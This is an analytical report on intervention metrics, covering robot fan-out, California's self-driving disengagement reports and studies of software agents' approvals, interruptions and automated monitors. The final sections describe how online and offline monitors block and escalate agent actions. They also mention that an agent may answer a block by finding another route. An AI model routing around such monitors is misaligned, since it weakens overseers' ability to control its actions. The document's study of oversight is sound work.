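Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run. If a robot needs five minutes of attention and then works alone for 15, its attention demand is 25% and its fan-out is 4, because the person can attend to three other robots during those 15 minutes. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats this fan-out as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently of one another.

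In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. They divided the time a robot is active by the time a person spends on it, which gives fan-out, the number of robots at work at any moment. To measure fan-out directly, they gave each player 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and counted how many were active on average. The average was 1.46 for robots that stopped at obstacles, 2.94 for robots that bounced off them and 5.11 for robots that planned a way around those nearby.

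The interaction effort implied by these results was about the same for all three types. The formula predicts this, because the players used the same controls for each. But the formula worked less well in other conditions. When players had to scroll a smaller screen, interaction effort was higher for the simplest robots than for the other two types. The simplest robot's fan-out also fell from 2.54 to 0.89 when it moved three times as fast.

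Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving each robot alone until it reached its goal or stopped making progress. The resulting times were longer than those in actual use, because players redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end and set short goals for robots they didn't trust. People supervising software agents likely do the same, so an intervention count partly measures the supervisor's trust and foresight.

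Crandall and colleagues used measurements from people running one or two robots to predict how quickly others could complete a search with three. The predictions were mostly close, but in complex mazes with simpler robots, people were much faster than predicted because they placed robots in different areas and ignored any that had nothing to do. The formula can also be too optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms, which take up a person's attention needlessly.

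Firm C's agent needs 1,000 minutes of attention for every 6,000 minutes of work, or ten minutes an hour. By Olsen and Wood's formula, one person could keep at most six such agents at work. (Olsen and Goodrich's formula gives seven, because it includes an agent that is waiting for attention.) If the firm didn't count repairs, it would calculate four minutes an hour and a fan-out of 15. A programmer with 15 agents would need to give them 150 minutes of attention every hour.

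Even a fan-out of six is probably too high. Interaction effort includes choosing which robot to help, finding out what it has been doing, planning what to tell it and giving the command. Ten seconds may be enough to click on a prompt, but not to return to a half-forgotten task. If each approval took a minute, human time would rise to 1,500 minutes, or 25% of running time. The records also leave out the time spent writing the 200 requests. At five minutes each, those would add 1,000 minutes and reduce the fan-out from six to three, even with ten-second approvals. Time spent watching the agent would reduce it further.

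### Switching on automatic approval

Suppose Firm C switches on automatic approval and gives the same agent the same work. The 600 prompts disappear, and the agent carries out the 12 actions that people had refused. The last column shows what happens if each of the 12 needs a 30-minute repair. Both columns for automatic approval assume that people ask for no other changes and interrupt as often as before.

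| Measure | Approval required | Automatic approval, no extra repairs | Automatic approval, 12 extra repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human events per task | 3.45 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Share of actions with a gate | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Hours between interruptions | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Refusals, interruptions and repairs per task | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Human time as a share of running time | 16.7% | 15% | 21% |

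Human events per task fall by at least 85%, which could easily be mistaken for a great improvement in the agent. The firm saves only 100 minutes of approvals, and four extra repairs would take longer than that. If all 12 actions need repair, people spend more time on the agent than before, and the narrower count returns to 0.31 per task because each refusal has become a repair. That count gives a refusal and a repair equal weight, although a refusal takes ten seconds and a repair takes half an hour. If one of the 12 actions deleted a customer's data, even the time spent would be a poor measure of the harm.

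### A counting rule

Another team could apply the following rule to its own records:

1. Treat each original request as one task, including every restart. Don't count writing the request as an intervention, but record the time it took.
2. Measure running time only while the agent is working. Leave out waiting time and any time when a person has control.
3. Count a human event whenever a person approves, refuses, answers, advises, interrupts, takes over, restarts or repairs. Treat everything the person does about one problem before the agent resumes as a single event.
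4. Exclude decisions made by software, such as automatic approvals, denials and restarts. Record time spent watching, but don't count it as an event.
5. Record who or what started each event, when it happened, what it changed and how many minutes it took.
6. Count refusals, interruptions, takeovers, restarts and repairs as interventions. Report approvals, answers and remote advice separately.
7. Include repairs made within 14 days of the end of a task, and wait until that period has passed for every task before publishing the count.
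8. Have two people classify the same sample of events independently, and publish how often they agree.

Under this rule, Firm C's original records contain 62 interventions in 200 tasks, reported alongside 588 approvals and 40 answers.

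## Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements, meaning switches from automated to manual driving that met the state's definition. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results every year, and journalists, campaigners and the companies used them to judge the cars. In April 2026 the DMV replaced this intervention metric after concluding that it gave little insight into safety.

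### What California counted

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a car's departure from autonomous mode counted in three cases:

- after a detected failure of the technology
- when safe operation required the test driver to take manual control immediately
- in a car without a driver, when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required the switch.

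A driver who took over to refuel the car or end a shift did not have to report a disengagement. Some disengagements happened because the technology switched itself off. In October 2021, rounding errors shut down the automated driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A simple count of disengagements gives a shutdown like that the same weight as a driver calmly taking over at a confusing junction.

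Every company with a testing permit had to file an annual report of each car's monthly miles and disengagements. For each disengagement, the company had to state the type of road, the cause in plain language, whether a driver was aboard, and who or what initiated it.

These reports left out much of the cars' driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists private roads, testing in other states, simulation and any system below SAE Level 3 as excluded, so miles driven with Level 2 features, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), didn't count. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which they need to run a commercial service.

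Most of the leading company's driving came to be exempt from the reports because it counted as deployment. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies' test miles over about the same period total roughly 23 million, based on the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) and its announcements for the next two years. Even if Waymo had driven all those test miles, the reports would have left out well over half of its driving.

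### Miles per disengagement

Companies reported the table's figures to the DMV for years running from December to November. Waymo's first two rows come from CDRinfo's *Latest DMV Report Shows Self-driving Cars May Still Need a Driver* (2018) and its third from Waymo (2019). The first two rows for Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, come from Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. The 2019 rows combine Claims Journal (2020) with thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, a copy of a Verge article. The 2024 and 2025 rows come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

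| Company | Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| Waymo | 2017 | 352,544 | 63 | 5,596 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| Waymo | 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Cruise | 2016 | about 10,000 | about 185 | 54 |
| Cruise | 2017 | 131,675 | 105 | 1,254 |
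| Cruise | 2019 | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Aurora | 2019 | 13,429 | about 142 | 94 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Waymo's distance per disengagement nearly quadrupled in nine years, and Cruise's rose more than 200-fold in three. Changes that large probably reflect some real improvement. Comparisons between companies are much harder to interpret. In 2025 Zoox drove three times as far per disengagement as Waymo, although Waymo was by then providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

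### What moved the figures

Companies decided for themselves which switches to manual driving were necessary for safety, and those decisions could greatly change the reported rate. In its 2016 report, quoted by Electronic Design, Waymo said its cars left autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year and described the vast majority of these switches as routine. It reported 124. If the full number was 5,000, for example, its cars drove 127 miles per switch but 5,128 miles per reported switch, a forty-fold difference. Waymo was entitled to leave out routine switches, but outsiders couldn't check its decisions because they had no list of the excluded events.

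Waymo's own publicity made it harder to see how often its test drivers took over. Waymo (2018) described disengagements as occasions when a test driver takes manual control of a car in autonomous mode, so a reader would have assumed that this happened only 63 times in 2017.

When a company reports few disengagements, a handful of judgements about how to classify takeovers can change its ranking. If Zoox had classified another 40 takeovers as safety-related in 2025, its figure would have fallen to 20,227 miles, about the same as Waymo's.

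A company's instructions to its test drivers also affect its disengagement rate. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles and meets 200 situations in which the driver doubts that the car will cope, although it would cope with 190 of them. If the company tells drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and reports each takeover, it gets 500 miles per disengagement. If it tells them to wait until the car has clearly gone wrong, it gets 10,000. The more cautious instruction produces the worse figure even though the car is equally good in both cases.

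Routes have a similar effect. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 20,000 miles on freeways and every 1,000 miles on city streets. A company that does 90% of its driving on freeways will report about 6,900 miles per disengagement, while one that does 10% will report about 1,100. Readers couldn't correct for this, because companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not how many miles they drove on each type.

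The purpose of the testing affects both the routes and the software. Engineers looking for faults may send a new version to places where the last one performed poorly, while a team preparing a demonstration may repeat routes that the car already handles. When Nuro's figure fell by two-thirds in 2025, Consumer Watchdog treated the drop as evidence against the robotaxi that Nuro was developing with Uber and Lucid. Harder tests could also have caused the drop, and the annual averages can't show which explanation is right.

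### The companies' objections and the case for the reports

The companies criticized the metric after the 2019 figures came out. Waymo argued that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev. Cruise called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully show whether a car is ready for commercial use, and Aurora called the metric "misguided". Aurora had an obvious reason to object, since its cars averaged only 94 miles per disengagement, but Waymo and Cruise objected despite having far better figures.

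Waymo had been less dismissive a year earlier, when it announced a 50% fall in its disengagement rate and a 96% increase in the miles between disengagements. The two positions are compatible if a company trusts the metric for tracking its own progress but not for comparing itself with others. The California DMV took a similar view, describing the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

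Consumer Watchdog defended the reports as "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Little other information was available. Claims Journal (2018) noted that other states had attracted companies by not requiring such disclosures. The reports' descriptions of what caused disengagements could also show which situations a car handled poorly, which the rates could not.

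Consumer Watchdog argued that the reports showed the cars weren't safe enough to run without a driver. That doesn't follow from the counts, because a takeover, whether started by the driver or the system, doesn't mean the car would otherwise have crashed.

The DMV could have addressed these flaws by improving the reports instead of ending them. It could have asked for miles by road type and a total of all takeovers, including those that companies considered routine. A California bill, AB 3061, would have extended disengagement reports to deployed cars, but it didn't become law.

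### The rule since April 2026

The California DMV formally proposed new regulations in April 2025, modified them twice after public comments and adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The Teamsters union sued the DMV over permits for heavy trucks, not over this change in reporting (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

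Companies no longer file disengagement reports. The table summarises what they report instead, based on the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and accounts of the change by the DMV and the Assembly.

| Report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because of a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
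| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active lane, can't continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
| Miles | Distance driven in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |
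| Crashes | Crashes that companies must report under the federal rules | Testing and deployment |
| Notices of noncompliance | A police officer alleges a traffic violation by the car | Testing and deployment |

The first four reports became compulsory for test cars 120 days after the regulations took effect. That would be late August 2026 if the regulations took effect on the day of adoption. Companies now report monthly during testing instead of once a year.

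The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the change by describing the old rule as covering "any deactivation" of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The old definition was narrower, and Waymo had relied on it to leave out thousands of routine switches. The stakeholders who asked for the change wanted to avoid reporting such events, but the old text already allowed that.

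The new count limits companies' discretion in one respect, because they must report every system failure that leads to a takeover, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened. But they still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. If a test driver takes over because the car misjudged a cyclist's speed, the event arguably counts, since the definition includes degraded performance. But the company could say that its equipment and software were working as designed and that the car just made a poor prediction.

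### When no driver is aboard

The concept of disengagement applies best to cars with a driver ready to take the wheel. A driverless car that can't continue will usually stop, and any help comes from a remote worker or someone sent to the scene. Juliussen (2024) notes in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that driverless cars disengage only for hardware and software problems and that companies report few such cases. According to the California State Assembly, driverless testing accounted for nearly half of all test miles in the final reporting year.

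Combining tests with and without a driver can make a company's disengagement rate improve even if its cars have not. Suppose a company drives a million miles with test drivers and has 100 disengagements, or one every 10,000 miles. The next year it gets the same result with test drivers and adds a million driverless miles with two disengagements. Its combined rate is then one disengagement about every 19,600 miles, almost twice the distance of the year before.

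The 2025 figures in the table seem to avoid this problem. Waymo, Zoox and Nuro together drove 4.7 million miles, which is close to the state's total for testing with a driver. But if the figures cover only that testing, they don't describe Waymo's driverless cars.

### Remote advice and remote driving

The California DMV's new definitions distinguish two kinds of remote help for driverless cars. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, or changes its goals, while the car keeps driving. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, such as steering and braking. The DMV's older *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) covered both roles with one term, "remote operator", for someone who monitored the car and might or might not be able to drive it.

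In the earlier example of a delivery van and a fallen tree, a remote assistant tells the van which side of the tree to pass on, and the van still chooses its path and speed. A remote driver would steer the van past the tree. Only remote driving is a takeover, so only the miles driven remotely are subtracted from the exposure.

Remote help can be far more frequent than disengagements. In November 2023, soon after California took away Cruise's driverless permits, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that remote staff assisted its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise also told CNBC that its cars started a remote session every four to five miles, while its last figure in the table is one disengagement every 12,221 miles. Both figures can be right, because they describe different events in different years, and some remote sessions may have required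 only a glance. But anyone who judged the cars' independence by disengagements alone would have missed nearly all of this help.

Needing assistance 2% to 4% of the time also limits how many cars one person can serve. The fan-out formula used for robots gives a maximum of 25 to 50 cars per person, assuming no two cars need help at the same moment.

Later disclosures have revealed more about staffing than about how often cars needed help. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo maintains that the assistants advise the cars and don't drive them. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff could also take direct control as a last resort. Neither company disclosed how often its cars needed help, and this can't be worked out from the number of staff, because the same team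 could be handling many short requests or a few long ones.

Requests for remote help can also come all at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. That night would barely change the average rate of assistance over the year, although it was when the limits of remote help mattered most.

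It isn't clear how many of those stops would count under the new rules. The Assembly gives them as an example of immobilization, but the definition requires that someone retrieve the car or drive it. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, so some may have needed only advice or time. A car that stops, receives advice and drives on by itself seems to fall outside the definition. The new reports don't include a count of remote advice, so California still has no public measure of how often driverless cars need it.

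### What crash rates add

Crashes per mile avoid several of these problems. A crash counts whether a test driver, a remote assistant or nobody was supervising, and a company can less easily call it routine. Crash rates can also be compared with those of human drivers, who have no disengagements to count. Most importantly, they measure harm, whereas a disengagement may have prevented harm or been unnecessary.

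Crash counts are still easy to misread. The California State Assembly reports 927 crashes by self-driving cars across the United States in twelve months. To turn that count into a rate, evaluators need the miles driven in the same places over the same period, which is why the new requirement to report deployed cars' miles is valuable. Crashes also vary in severity. Of 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its serious-crash rate is reliable.

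A crash rate doesn't show who was responsible. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. An inattentive driver can cause a rear-end collision, and so can a self-driving car that brakes for no good reason. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over such braking in 2023, and the DMV's new reports on hard braking may help distinguish the two causes.

Even a perfectly measured crash rate would be a poor measure of autonomy. Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles and have two crashes, but one asks for remote advice 200,000 times and the other 500 times. The first fleet is much less independent and needs far more staff. An ordinary taxi firm could achieve the same crash rate with no automation. A fleet could also keep its crash rate low by stopping whenever it was unsure, even if its stopped cars often blocked ambulances.

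Crash rates can also fail to reflect changes in what a fleet is allowed to do. On 17 November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban immediately reduced the cars' granted autonomy but didn't change their capability. It will probably change their crash rate, because they will now drive a different mix of roads.

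## What usage records show about software agents

Software agents can leave fuller records than test cars, because the program that runs an agent can log every prompt, action and interruption. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of such interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The data came from whole sessions in Claude Code and from a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls, such as one file edit or one message, from the company's public API. The Claude Code data allow detailed study of a single product, which people use mostly for programming, while the API data cover thousands of customers.

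### The longest turns

In this study, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was just as steady. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

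A typical session has about four turns, so a 45-minute turn occurs in roughly one session in 250. Anthropic considers these extreme turns more revealing than the median because they include the most ambitious uses. They help show where use is heading, but the median is more useful to a firm that wants to know how long its programmers can usually leave the agent alone.

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy and lists several things that could change it, though the study measures only their net effect. Faster models shorten turns. One version of Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times as quickly as the standard one, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on output would take 18 minutes, with the same work and no more human involvement. Subagents also shorten turns because they work in parallel, so three 15-minute jobs take 15 minutes instead of 45. More ambitious tasks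 lengthen turns, and the product changes daily.

New users can also change the figure. After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell back to about 42 minutes, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose one turn in 1,000 exceeds 45 minutes, and new users then double the number of turns without adding any that long. Only one turn in 2,000 now exceeds 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though established users behave as before. Anthropic also suggests that people switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks after the holidays.

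The rise before January was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that capability alone would have produced a sharp jump at each launch, so users' growing trust, harder tasks and product improvements probably contributed. But capability alone could also cause a gradual rise if users need weeks to find out what a new model can do before they give it longer jobs.

### Why turn length can't be compared with the time horizon

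METR had estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, based on how long a person would need for the task. That is about seven times the 42-minute turn, which Anthropic measured by how long the agent ran. If Claude takes 40 minutes to do a job that would take a programmer five hours, METR would count five hours and Anthropic 40 minutes.

The two figures also differ in whether they account for failure. A 42-minute turn that produces useless code still counts as 42 minutes, whereas a time horizon depends on the agent's success rate. Users also decide which tasks enter Anthropic's data, so if nobody asks for a five-hour job, the records can't show whether Claude could have done one.

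Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't reason across the two metrics, but its main text concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang". The gap may well exist, but these two metrics don't measure its size.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

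The first result suggests that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. The second could suggest the opposite, but Anthropic attributes both to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

To see how this affects an intervention rate, suppose each group has 100 turns of ten actions each, and sessions without full automatic approval require consent for every action. Suppose also that both groups refuse 3% of requests for consent, the share Anthropic later reported for all Claude Code users.

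| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approval prompts | 800 | 600 |
| Refusals | 24 | 18 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| All human events | 805 | 609 |
| Refusals and interruptions | 29 | 27 |

As users gain experience, human events fall by 24% and interruptions rise by 80%, while the number of times people overrule the agent hardly changes. An evaluator could report any of the three as "the intervention rate". Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting each count separately, along with the share of sessions on automatic approval.

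The rise in interruptions has several possible causes. Experienced users may watch more closely or recognise trouble sooner, but they may also attempt harder tasks that need more human input. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably differ from those who try it a few times, and comparing the two groups doesn't show how much any individual changed.

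Product defaults make the approval figures harder to interpret. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the setting, so some people may have switched to automatic approval because they had just found an option they had always wanted. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so anyone who repeated the study would find many new users working without routine prompts from their first session, whether or not they trusted the agent more than earlier users did.

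The share of sessions on full automatic approval also doesn't capture permissions granted by standing rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A session under such a broad rule may contain hardly any approvals without counting as fully automatic.

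Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. In 500,000 sessions, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Human involvement in simple and complex tasks

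In the API data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence. It can't test the second explanation directly because it doesn't know how experienced API users are.

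Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. For example, an agent may be screening a message written by a person who has no part in directing the agent. If p is the true share of calls with human involvement and f is the share of the remaining calls that Claude wrongly classifies as having it, then

reported share = p + (1 − p) × f

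If f is 20% for both kinds of task, the true shares are about 84% and 59%, and the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 25. But if Claude makes this mistake for half of the simple calls without human involvement and for none of the complex ones, the true shares are 74% and 67%, and the gap shrinks to 7 points. An evaluator who knows only that neither figure is too low therefore can't tell how large the true difference is.

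They are upper bounds only on the involvement visible in a call's context, which leaves out any later review of the finished work.

Across all tasks, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These are shares of calls, so agents that make more calls have more effect on the percentages. If nine agents each make ten calls under human supervision and a tenth makes 910 without it, people supervise 90% of the agents but only 9% of the calls.

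Calls that scored high for autonomy often scored low for risk. On Anthropic's scales from 1 to 10, routine checks of whether a system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Some groups of calls scored high on both, but Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests. It also can't tell whether the trades that agents ordered took place.

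### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a fall of 39%. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of increased autonomy than the fall in interventions alone, because staff might also intervene less if they were paying less attention, but that would not make the agent succeed more often.

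However, the number of interventions per session can fall just because sessions get shorter. If the average session shrank from 54 actions to 33 over those months, people intervened once every ten actions both before and after. The two trends may also describe different work, since the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the intervention figure is an average per session.

Anthropic's later *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, similarly reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

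In this report, a Claude model judged a session successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections, so the success rate partly measures interventions. Suppose Claude produces usable code in 100 sessions and staff correct details in 40 of them, which gives a success rate of 60%. If staff later correct details in only 20 of 100 similar sessions, and the judge sees no need for correction in the other 80, the rate rises to 80% even though the code is no better. A check that doesn't depend on the user's behaviour, such as a fixed set of tests, would separate improvements in the code from changes in how often users correct it.

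### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as done) and execution (which files to change and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to Claude or the user.

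On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. An intervention rate wouldn't show this split. A user who writes one detailed plan and then says nothing for an hour may have made nearly all the important decisions, while another may send 20 short messages and leave the main choices to Claude.

A prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was around eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It also rose with the user's expertise in the task, from about five actions per prompt for novices to 12 for experts.

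Some of that difference comes from the work experts do. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

The number of actions per prompt also affects how to read the February interruption rates. If new users interrupt in 5% of turns and their turns have five actions, they interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt in 9% of turns and their turns have 12 actions, they interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions. Interruptions per action would then fall with experience, even though interruptions per turn rise. This calculation is only an illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code. An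 accountant using Claude Code for the first time may be an expert in the reconciliation she wants to automate.

The study can't show whether experts correct Claude more often than novices do, because Claude rated users' expertise partly by who tended to correct whom. The study does suggest that expertise helps when things go wrong. Novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Some long runs without an intervention may therefore occur because the user knew what to ask for, and some sessions may have no later corrections because the user gave up.

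Neither Claude Code study includes non-interactive use in its main measures, although Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. A job started by a program may run with nobody present, so the studies probably leave out many of the most autonomous uses.

### Human help on OpenAI's longer tasks

OpenAI has published comparable figures for its own researchers. It used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task researchers gave to agents, whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone intervened. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several bands of task length. But OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention.

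This figure helps to separate success from autonomy. Suppose agents succeed at 40 of 100 such tasks. If more than half of those successes involved an intervention, agents completed fewer than 20 tasks without one. Someone who saw only the success rate might assume that agents could complete all 40 unaided.

The figure is the share of tasks with at least one intervention, so a task in which the researcher answered one question counts the same as one in which she rewrote half the code. The analysis also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If people step in more often when success is hard to define, this exclusion makes agents look more independent than they are.

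OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. Such rapid growth in agent-hours can by itself lower the number of interventions per agent-hour. Suppose a researcher intervenes six times an hour however many agents she runs. If she goes from one agent to three, the rate falls from six per agent-hour to two, because the same amount of supervision is split among three agents.

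### Data from one company about its own product

Anthropic's studies cover only its own models, and Claude made most of the classifications. Privacy rules kept the company from inspecting the underlying records, although it checked the results against internal data where it could. Outsiders can check even less. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that agents can safely have more latitude, and in advising against rules that would require people to approve every action. However, it published the fall in its longest turns, the caveats about its upper bounds and the rival explanations, all of which it could have omitted for a better headline.

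There is little evidence beyond Anthropic's own. Jellyfish Research, an outside analyst, combined Claude Code logs with records of work on GitHub, but it studied the same product and defined a turn differently. Anthropic cites a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025), who found that the agents firms use in production tend to be simple and to work under human supervision. It also cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. Both findings are broadly consistent with Anthropic's, but neither includes a comparable intervention rate.

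Access to a company's internal records doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data for its review that autumn but redacted much of the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to a post reproduced by ETV Bharat.

### Whether an automated stop counts

Other programs are increasingly the first to stop an agent. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September post that introduced Anthropic's research automation index, also includes figures on the oversight of agents inside the company. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and a second, offline monitor examined transcripts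 afterwards.

| Event | Number | Human event? |
|---|---|---|
| The online monitor analyses a decision | More than 1 billion in August | No |
| The online monitor blocks a decision | About 1 in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in August | No |
| The offline monitor flags a transcript for more automated review | About 100,000 a week | No |
| The system sends a case to a person | About 50 a week | Yes, if the person reviews it |

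An intervention, as defined here, is something a person does, so none of the 21,000 blocks count. Each of the 50 weekly cases counts if the reviewer stops the agent or reverses its work, but not if the reviewer reads the transcript and changes nothing, because that doesn't correct the agent.

Leaving automated blocks out of the intervention rate makes sense for estimating how much staff time agents need or how independently they work. It would be misleading in a safety report, because an agent that software blocked 100 times would have the same intervention rate as one that never needed blocking. Automated blocks therefore belong in a separate column. Adding them to human interventions would hide the difference between an agent that needs a person and one that works within limits enforced by software.

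A rate of automated stops also depends heavily on the monitor. A stricter monitor would raise the rate without any change in the agents, and one that missed more violations would lower it. Anthropic's internal rate was one block in 47,000 decisions, while a Claude Code customer found an automatic denial in 10% of sessions. Part of the difference is the unit. If a session has four turns of ten actions and each action counts as one decision, Anthropic's rate implies a block in about one session in 1,200, which is still less than a hundredth of the customer's rate. The monitors may apply different thresholds, or the agents may be doing different work, so these rates don't show that Anthropic's agents behave better.

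Automated stops can also cause human events. In auto mode, Claude may respond to a block by finding another route or by asking the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if the agent can't make progress. Suppose three blocks in a row trigger this after 100 actions of a 400-action session, and the user must approve each of the remaining 300. A log that links the approvals to the blocks shows that the monitor's decisions caused the extra approvals, while a simple count might suggest that the user had become more cautious.

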